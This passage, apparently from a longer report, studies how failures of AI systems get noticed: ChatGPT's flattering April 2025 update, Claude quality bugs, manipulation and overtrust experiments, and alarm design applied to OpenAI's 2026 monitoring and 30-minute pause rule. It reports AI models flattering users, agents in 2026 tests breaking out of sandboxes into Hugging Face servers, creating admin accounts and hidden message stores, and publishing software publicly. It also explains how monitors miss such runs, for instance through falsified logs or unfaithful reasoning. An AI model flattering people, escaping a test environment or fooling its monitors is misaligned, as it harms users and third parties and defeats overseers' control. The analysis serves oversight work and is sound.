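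## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and what users noticed

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users noticed within days that an update had made the chatbot absurdly flattering, a fault OpenAI had failed to catch before release. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to agree with and praise people whether or not they deserve it. The break-ins of 2026, by contrast, began in company tests that no customer could see.

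### What OpenAI changed

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers train a model partly with reward signals, which score its answers on qualities such as accuracy and safety. The model learns to give answers that score well overall. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

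People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had each looked useful separately, but together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential."

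### The testers who thought something was off

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the best few, giving each to some users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH praised people too much and pushed too hard to keep the conversation going.

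| Check before release | Result | Could it reveal flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of ability and behavior | Generally good | No, none of them measured it |
| Safety tests | Among the best of the versions | Unlikely, as they mostly covered malicious users |
| A/B test | Users liked it | No, flattery could raise the score |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt it was "slightly off" | Yes |

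The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team talked about flattery among themselves but passed on only a complaint about tone. But if the employees are right, the warning was less vague than OpenAI's account suggests.

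OpenAI released HH anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers' judgment. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check and points out that relying on qualitative judgment "feels risky." Holding HH back would have meant giving up the gain seen in the A/B test because of a harm nobody had measured.

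The good results were also less independent than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and those ratings were also among the measures in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Of the evidence in the table, only the testers' impression didn't share this weakness and could still reveal flattery.

Still, a company can't cancel every update that someone dislikes. Whether it was unreasonable to release this one depends partly on how often the testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published that record.

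### From release to rollback

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete, and users complain at once |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes its standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
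| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

It took about three days to recognize the problem and five to remove the update from a product that 500 million people used each week. Users could help so quickly because the fault was fully visible in ChatGPT's replies. Anyone who doubted a screenshot could check within seconds by typing in a silly idea and seeing whether ChatGPT praised it.

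The person who asked about the soggy cereal cafe ran a better test than the A/B test, because they already knew the idea was bad and could tell that the praise was false. Someone asking about a business they hope to open can't check the praise that way.

The people who complained may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may have gone on liking HH, as users in the A/B test had. But an A/B test averages everyone's reactions, so a few people who see a real problem barely affect the result, whereas they can draw attention to it by posting convincing examples in public.

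OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. The first promise deals most directly with what went wrong in April, but it doesn't specify how strong a tester's impression has to be to block a release. The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

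### The flattery that users did not report

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

Users had hinted at this problem in March, though not through complaints. Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

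The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis or which version was involved, but they show that complaints are a poor way to detect such harm. A person who believes ChatGPT has shown them a hidden truth has no reason to report a fault, and nobody else can see the conversation.

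The harm may also be too rare for users to recognize as a pattern. After releasing a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about one user in 1,400, which would amount to 560,000 people. Only OpenAI could see enough conversations to find them. Some users preferred the more harmful behavior, complaining that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend.

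### Why Anthropic's bugs took longer to find

Users of Anthropic's Claude complained about worse answers in August and early September 2025, and they were right. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident record, reports that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to the model Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), that bug misrouted requests and affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests during its worst hour, on August 31. Another bug corrupted some models' output starting August 25, and a third affected the smaller model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

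By late August, developers were sharing bad answers from Claude on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Like ChatGPT's users, they could compare answers online, but they reported different problems. One person might get stray characters and another broken code, while someone else who tried the same request could easily get a good answer. Some suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting Claude or secretly swapping models. Anthropic denied reducing quality on purpose and later described "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause."

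Much the same happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made Claude keep losing its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it told Claude to write shorter messages, which made its code worse.

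Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests didn't reproduce the faults, and an unrelated change to the display hid the March 26 bug in most sessions. The company credits the solution to people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. An engineer can do much more with a report that Claude forgets why it edited a file whenever the user comes back from lunch, which points to idle sessions, than with a complaint that Claude seems dumber this week.

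| Fault | Who encountered it | How users reacted | Time until the company fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's March 2025 update | Everyone | Some wrote enthusiastic emails | More than four months, until GPT-5 |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Everyone, within two days | They mocked the same behavior in public | About 5 days |
| Claude's 2025 bugs | A minority, with varying symptoms | They posted complaints that didn't match | About a month |
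| Claude Code's 2026 faults | Different groups on different dates | They reported a general decline | 47 days from first change to last fix |

The two ChatGPT updates reached the same people through the same product, so comparing them is informative. HH flattered users so heavily that people laughed at it. If OpenAI had increased the flattery in ten small steps, the change might never have been obvious to users. All four faults also appeared in the answers themselves. If an agent answered users normally while breaking into someone else's server, they could not help detect it.

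### Whether people notice when a chatbot steers them

Experiments suggest that most people don't notice subtle manipulation, even within a single conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
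|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, about as many as would by chance. A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning did not significantly change the chatbot's influence, and 55.5 percent still chose a promoted book. Most people who noticed the open promotion could also identify the promoted books, so the main difficulty was noticing it. Choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, however, and people may be more suspicious when choosing a surgeon.

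*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants at ten points, and participants could flag any message they found suspicious. Eighty percent never flagged a manipulative message. Participants flagged flattery only 4 percent of the time and followed the accompanying suggestion 77 percent of the time, more than for any other tactic.

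The 77 percent doesn't measure the effect of flattery, because no group received the same suggestions without the compliments. People may also have noticed a compliment and not bothered to flag it. The test of warnings was better controlled. People followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative suggestions without a warning, and 53.7 percent when a cartoon dog barked at the moment of manipulation and they could dismiss it without replying. They didn't flag significantly more messages with the dog, so a timely warning can apparently protect people without making them better at reporting manipulation.

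People may even reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a relationship. OpenAI's A/B test would have registered the higher ratings, trust and willingness to return as success, without detecting the effects on participants' conviction or their relationships.

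Some users catch flattery by testing for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Users compared ChatGPT's answers with another chatbot's, proposed business ideas they knew were weak, or pretended to be someone else. These checks work because an honest adviser and a flatterer would respond differently. But the researchers searched for posts about flattery, so their sample can't show how many users never suspected it. They also found that some people coping with trauma or isolation wanted the affirmation.

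### The emergency robot

People may keep trusting a machine even after they have seen it fail. In the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), which predates ChatGPT, a robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and then a smoke alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot during the emergency, although half had seen it perform poorly on the way to the room.

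Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot. In some trials, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. When the volunteers later opened the door, they saw smoke in the hallway they had come through and the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure.

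Following the robot may have been sensible, since it was pointing away from the smoke. The smaller follow-up trials are more troubling. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in, though not all of them followed the robot. The trials had only 42 volunteers in total, mostly students, who may have assumed a university wouldn't let its robot lead them into danger.

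Later experiments only partly test the result. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a smoke alarm was set off around 112 unsuspecting people, about 95 percent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. In the one condition that *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail, 12 of 14 people followed the robot. But that robot had made no earlier mistake, so the trial confirms that people follow robots but doesn't show that they keep following one after it makes a mistake.

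A virtual experiment varied the robot's track record. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports the share of people who followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way to an exit.

| | No crowd | A crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot had made no mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot had made a mistake | 60% | Under 12% |

The robot's mistake alone reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points. When people could also see others running the other way, the drop was at least 33 points. The participants were in a virtual building and faced no real danger, and Wagner reports that his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical robots have had mixed results. If the pattern holds for chatbots, people are much more likely to act on their own doubts when they can see that others have stopped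 trusting the machine. ChatGPT's users could see that in April 2025 because the mockery was public, but someone confiding in a chatbot in private can't see how others are reacting.

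## Alarm design from Three Mile Island to OpenAI's 30-minute rule

People who confide in a chatbot have little besides their own doubts to help them notice that something is wrong. Operators of dangerous systems usually have alarms as well, but alarms can leave them as confused as before. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators spent more than two hours working on the wrong problem.

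### What the operators at Three Mile Island saw

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve on a reactor at Three Mile Island opened to let off pressure, then failed to close, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* explains that the light meant only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators trusted the light and did not heed other signs of a leak.

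The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of what the cooling system held. Emergency pumps had come on automatically to replace it. But the operators had learned to keep the water in one tank at a set level, and it had risen above that level, so they cut the pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the reactor core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

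The operators at Three Mile Island thought the reactor had too much water when it was running short. They knew that something was wrong and tried to fix it, so normalcy bias doesn't describe their mistake well. The alarms did little to correct it. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the Kemeny Commission found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The operators could read the pressure and the temperature, but no instrument combined the two to show that the water was turning to steam.

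A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that the Three Mile Island control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. An operator had complained to his superiors about the room's problems after an incident in April 1978, but the company took no corrective action.

An AI company can repeat the mistake with the indicator light at Three Mile Island. A dashboard that reads "internet access: off" shows only a setting, which an agent may have found a way around. Anthropic and its contractor believed in 2026 that their test machines were offline, and they were wrong for months. A better indicator would try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment every few minutes and sound an alarm if it succeeded. OpenAI plans similar automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

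### Alarm floods and alarm fatigue

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, the control system had the opposite fault and showed a valve as open when it was shut. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists an excessive number of alarms among the things that made the operators less effective. It also lists their attempts to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The count usually given is 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is hardly long enough to read an alarm, let alone find out what caused it.

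Engineers call this an alarm flood, and they have since set limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, recommends that an operator get no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. ISA-18.2, an American standard, defines a flood as starting when one operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven was about 250 in ten minutes.

These limits protect people's attention, but people can still learn to ignore a rare alarm if it usually needs no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and compared the patient monitors' alarms with the video. About 87 percent of alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on the ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one, a pattern known as alarm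 fatigue. The study can't rule out that nurses with many alarms responded more slowly because they were busier, but ignoring an alarm is also a reasonable bet when 99 percent of them need no action.

Analysts who watch company networks for break-ins describe the same experience. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) relies on a survey and interviews, so the figure in its title isn't a count of alarms. Its more useful finding is that analysts often called an alarm false when the software had correctly detected odd behavior that had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator scanning the company's own network. The analysts had to investigate each of these alarms to rule out a threat, and doing so mostly taught them that alarms are harmless.

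### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Even a good alarm can cause alarm fatigue. Suppose a company carries out 100,000 test runs, 10 of them dangerous. Its alarm catches 99 percent of the dangerous runs and goes off by mistake in 1 percent of the safe ones, which would be excellent for any real monitor.

| | Runs | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
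| Safe | 99,990 | 999.9 | 98,990.1 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,009.8 | 98,990.2 |

The positive predictive value is the probability that an alarm signals a real event. Here it is 9.9 ÷ 1,009.8, or about 1 in 100. The alarm is rarely wrong about any given run, but there are so many safe runs that false alarms far outnumber true ones. The false alarm ratio is 99 percent, far worse than the roughly 70 percent for American tornado warnings.

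A larger share of alarms is real when danger is more common. If 1,000 of 100,000 runs were dangerous, the same alarm would sound for 990 dangerous runs and 990 safe ones, so half its alarms would be real. An operator should therefore take an alert more seriously when it comes from a hacking test with the safeguards switched off than when it comes from an agent filling in a spreadsheet. But people find alerts easiest to explain away during hacking tests.

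A second check can also make a weak alarm more useful. Suppose staff put each of the 1,010 flagged runs through another monitor of the same quality, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. The second monitor would flag 9.8 of the dangerous runs and only 10 of the safe ones, so a run that both monitors flag would be dangerous about half the time. This is why people are often right to seek confirmation of a warning.

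### When the second check repeats the first

The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Two language models that read the same transcript may both mistake a practice target for a real company, in which case the second adds nothing. The table assumes that the second check always repeats some share of the first alarm's mistakes and repeats the rest 1 percent of the time.

| Share of mistakes certain to fool both | False alarms left | Dangerous runs left | Chance that a twice-flagged run is dangerous |
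|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.8 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 percent | 109 | 9.8 | 1 in 12 |
| 50 percent | 505 | 9.8 | 1 in 53 |
| All | 1,000 | 9.8 | 1 in 103 |

Even a small overlap in the mistakes that two checks miss removes most of the benefit of adding the second. When one mistake in ten gets past both, the second check provides about a sixth of the benefit it seems to.

Two monitors that miss the same dangerous runs are a bigger risk than two that raise the same false alarms, because nobody investigates when no alarm sounds. If each monitor independently misses 1 percent of dangerous runs, and either one can raise the alarm, both will miss only 1 dangerous run in 10,000. If they miss the same runs, both will miss 1 in 100, and the two clean results may falsely reassure the operator. An agent could make both monitors miss the same run by falsifying its log, if both rely on that log.

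Requiring two alarms before acting also means missing more dangerous runs. The difference is small if each monitor catches 99 percent of them, but if each caught 70 percent, an operator who waited for both alarms would miss about half.

OpenAI's new monitoring system follows the two-check pattern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. The detectors pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine what the agent did, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. Because the two stages use partly different evidence, their mistakes should overlap less than if both read the same transcript. But the mistakes may still overlap enough to matter, since the table shows that even a small overlap does.

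### When a weak alarm justifies a pause

An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 sounds useless. It has nevertheless raised the chance of danger about a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and whether that is enough to act on depends on the stakes. An operator should pause when

probability of danger × loss the pause would prevent > cost of pausing

Suppose, using invented figures, that a break-in would cost $10 million and that stopping a run for two hours to investigate would cost $10,000. Pausing a very large training run might cost $200,000.

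| Evidence | Chance of danger | Expected loss | Pause if it costs $10,000? | Pause if it costs $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | No | No |
| One alarm | 1 in 100 | About $100,000 | Yes | No |
| Two independent alarms | 1 in 2 | About $5 million | Yes | Yes |

At the lower price, pausing after a single alarm saves about ten times what it costs on average, even though the alarm is almost certainly false. For every 100,000 runs, the company would pause about 1,010 times, at a cost of about $10 million, and prevent about $99 million in losses. But 1,000 of those pauses would be for false alarms, and staff who judged the policy by how often it was right would want to scrap it.

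The calculation should count only the loss that the pause would prevent. A pause may prevent little if it interrupts the danger without anyone finding the cause, as OpenAI's two-day interruption in July did. If one pause in five led to a fix, the expected benefit of stopping for one alarm would fall to $20,000, still twice the cost.

It also matters whose losses the company counts. Much of the harm in July fell on Hugging Face. If the company running the test would bear only $500,000 of the $10 million, its own expected loss after one alarm is $5,000, and continuing looks cheaper. The operator then reads the alarm correctly and still lets the run continue, because it doesn't count the victims' losses.

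The easiest way to make weak alarms useful is to make pauses less disruptive, for example by stopping one command instead of a whole test. OpenAI sells a coding tool with an optional mode in which a second model reviews any command that needs special permission before it runs, and can block it or ask the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sample tested from the Hugging Face incident. A false alarm might delay the user by a minute. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar monitor that the company had adopted for long-running models used internally. It pauses the session first and lets the user resume it if the alarm was false.

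### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a more general rule on August 18, 2026, four weeks after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra, it also covers all other tool use.

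The rule's main strength is that it reverses the burden of proof. McLuckie concluded in 1973 that whoever issues a warning bears that burden, and OpenAI's staff seem to have worked that way on June 27, since the test continued while nobody had proved it was dangerous. Under the new rule, anyone who wants the test to continue has to show that it is safe. People can still talk, search and ask for second opinions, but after half an hour the test should be paused while they do so.

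The rule should also make it easier for an engineer to pause an expensive run. A student who left the smoke-filled room to get help risked looking foolish, but an engineer who pauses a run because the half hour is up is only following instructions and doesn't have to persuade calm colleagues that there is an emergency.

The two half hours add up to one hour from when the monitors notice something. That would have been fast enough for the main events of July. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on Hugging Face's servers to control of several systems. On July 19, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a pause within half an hour of the alert would have come before they did. However, that alert came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning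 and actions. The rule would have helped on July 19 only if staff had also applied it to alerts from security tools.

An hour is too long for some other harms. One of Anthropic's models uploaded software to a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

The 30-minute rule gives staff a second half hour on the alerts that have passed the most checks. The pause rule makes that half hour hard to justify, at least for severe alerts. If the $10 million of damage in the invented example builds up evenly over 13 hours, each half hour does about $385,000 of damage when the danger is real, while a half-hour pause costs $2,500. Letting the run continue while staff investigate costs about $192,000 in expected damage if the alarm has a 1 in 2 chance of being real. If the chance is 1 in 100, it costs $3,850, so pausing first is still slightly cheaper.

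OpenAI may have good reasons for the delay. Stopping a large training run can cost much more than $2,500, and people are more likely to follow a rule that lets them dismiss an obvious false alarm first. OpenAI also treats the arrangement as temporary and says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

### What could wear the rule down

One danger is having too many alerts to investigate. If the 100,000 runs in the example took place in a single day and each of the 1,010 alarms took half an hour to investigate, the company would need about 63 people doing nothing else for an eight-hour shift. OpenAI avoids this by paging people only for the most severe alerts, but then the software's ranking determines whether anyone is paged. At Hugging Face in July, there seems to have been an alert over the weekend that paged nobody because its priority was too low.

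Better models will reduce the number of alerts, but not necessarily the share that are false. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags mean less work for the people on call, but if the number of dangerous runs in the worked example fell from 10 to 5 and the alarm stayed the same, only 1 alarm in about 200 would be real. Staff who see fewer real cases have less reason to believe the next alarm, so a company has to keep improving its alarms as its models improve.

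Staff could also follow the rule without achieving its purpose, because "false positive" has two meanings. It can mean that the monitor was wrong about what happened, or that it was right but the behavior has an innocent explanation. The security analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed used the term in both senses. On June 27, responders correctly traced the alert to a hacking test, and someone in their position today could close it as a false positive on those grounds, well within 30 minutes. The rule would have helped in June only if it had required staff to show that the agents couldn't get out, which tracing the alert to its source doesn't do.

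Commercial pressure may also discourage staff from pausing a run. OpenAI writes that its new security requirements have brought great cost and delay, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted its large training run on August 28, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but the people who have to pause a run at 3 a.m. will know how much the last pause cost and how keen their employer was to end it.

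A page also does nothing if nobody answers it. OpenAI says it is building a way to end tests automatically when staff don't respond within a short time. Until that works, the burden of proof reverses only if someone responds. If everyone who gets the page assumes a colleague is handling it, the run continues, as it would have under the old arrangement. The automatic stop is probably the most important of the planned changes, because the run would then end if people did nothing.

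The last danger is that the alarm doesn't go off. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, including work at Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what is driving the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company designs its training to make models unlikely to learn to lie in their reasoning. However, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that Pachocki said in September that such monitoring could become harder and that OpenAI was working to strengthen it. If the alarm in the worked example caught half of the dangerous runs instead of 99 percent, staff would receive almost the same number of alerts and would see nothing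 in their daily work to show that the alarm had gotten worse.

### Whether the new monitors would have caught the breach

OpenAI's best evidence for its new system is its claim that the current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. METR and Redwood Research say that their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and that they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

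A useful alarm also has to avoid flagging harmless runs, and OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless runs from the same week the monitors would have flagged. An alarm that paged staff about every run would also have caught the breach, but after so many false alarms, staff would have been ignoring it by July 11. A fairer test would use old records that weren't used to improve the monitors, and would report false alarms as well as detections.

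The counterfactual also ends with staff being paged, and they would still have had to stop the test, which they didn't do on June 27. The claim that the breach was preventable therefore depends on the 30-minute rule as much as on the monitors. OpenAI could test the rule by publishing how many severe alerts it has had since August, how many of those staff dismissed within half an hour, how many led to a pause, and how often a dismissed alert later proved real.

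### Practicing the shutdown

People who have never stopped a system in an emergency may not know how. The Kemeny Commission found that training at Three Mile Island might have been adequate for normal operation but paid too little attention to serious accidents. The written procedure for a stuck valve left out the fact that water would keep escaping until someone closed a backup valve. At another plant in 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open, and operators had interfered with the emergency pumps much as operators later did at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none in the 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident.

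RAND Europe, a policy research institute, similarly argues in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that companies and governments should decide in advance how they will detect an AI system that has escaped human control, whom they will alert, and how they will contain it. OpenAI's August 2026 plan covers much of this, including who may approve restarting a run. It includes automated attacks on the company's own defenses but doesn't mention drills for the people who are paged.

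The events of July show why such drills would be worthwhile, since stopping the AI systems took several steps over ten days. OpenAI needed about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert to begin stopping the test. Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They reported shutting down all work involving that family of models by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI has since begun building tools to find and halt every test of a given kind at once.

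Clearing up what the agents left behind mattered as much as stopping them. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator control. If OpenAI had paused the first agents and restarted with fresh ones, the new agents could have continued what the old ones were doing.

A useful drill would plant a fake dangerous run without warning the people on call. It would record how soon someone answered the page, whether they paused the run when they couldn't explain the alert, and how long every copy took to stop. It should also test the decision to restart, which OpenAI got wrong in early July. Hawaii's emergency agency had practiced sending a missile alert for months but had never planned how to cancel one.

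Staff who expect drills may mistake a real alert for one, just as Claude mistook a real company for part of an exercise. The 30-minute rule offers some protection, because an engineer who thinks an alert is probably a drill hasn't conclusively shown that it is false, and so should still pause the run.

Automatic shutdown would remove the need for a quick human decision, but people could still undo it. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were needed and started automatically, but the operators turned them down because they trusted a misleading indicator light and water-level reading. An AI company that builds an automatic stop will need to decide what evidence someone must have before switching the system back on, and that evidence should come from a source other than the dashboard that had shown no problem.

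## Aviation's confidential reports and the Post Office's helpline

An automatic alarm catches only the kinds of trouble its designers thought of. For anything else, a person has to notice something odd and report it to someone who will take it seriously. Since 1976, American aviation has had a channel for such reports, set up after a crash that closely repeated another airline's near miss. In Britain, the Post Office's telephone helpline took calls for years about false losses shown by its accounting software, while the Post Office prosecuted people over those losses.

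### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 to approach Dulles Airport, near Washington, while it was still 44 nautical miles away. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

The captain had seen a sign of the danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 1975 accident report that he had noticed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the chart for a nearby stretch of the route. He decided that it didn't apply to his position and never asked the controller about it. About half an hour earlier, a pilot on another flight had received a similar clearance, asked how low it was safe to go, and landed safely with radar guidance.

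Another crew had made the same mistake in October. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed safely, and realized what they had done only when they went over the chart afterward. They reported it through a program their airline had started that January, which let pilots describe incidents anonymously and without punishment. The airline was United, according to an old NASA newsletter.

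United followed up on the report by contacting the Dulles tower. It came to believe that controllers would in future give this clearance only when flights were about 30 miles out, and would watch those flights on radar when they had time. It also had several of its pilots review the chart. All of them read it correctly, so United saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. United did remind its own crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own, but the reminder didn't reach TWA's crews.

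Asking several pilots was a weak test. If one pilot in ten would misread the chart, five pilots picked at random would all read it correctly 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Pilots whose company asks them to look carefully at a chart also have an easier job than a crew reading it while descending through turbulence.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) attributes the missed chance to the lack of a system for passing this information between airlines. The accident report suggests that this was only part of the problem. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and TWA wrote to the FAA in July 1970 that unclear clearances were potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but canceled it six months later. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they hadn't known pilots might misunderstand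 the phrase. The NTSB found that the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion, which it had known about for several years, contributed to the accident.

A better channel might therefore not have saved Flight 514. The FAA had already heard the general complaint and left it unresolved. United's report would have been harder to ignore, because it involved a specific airport and chart and a crew that had nearly hit the ground, but the FAA would have had only six weeks to act on it.

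### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

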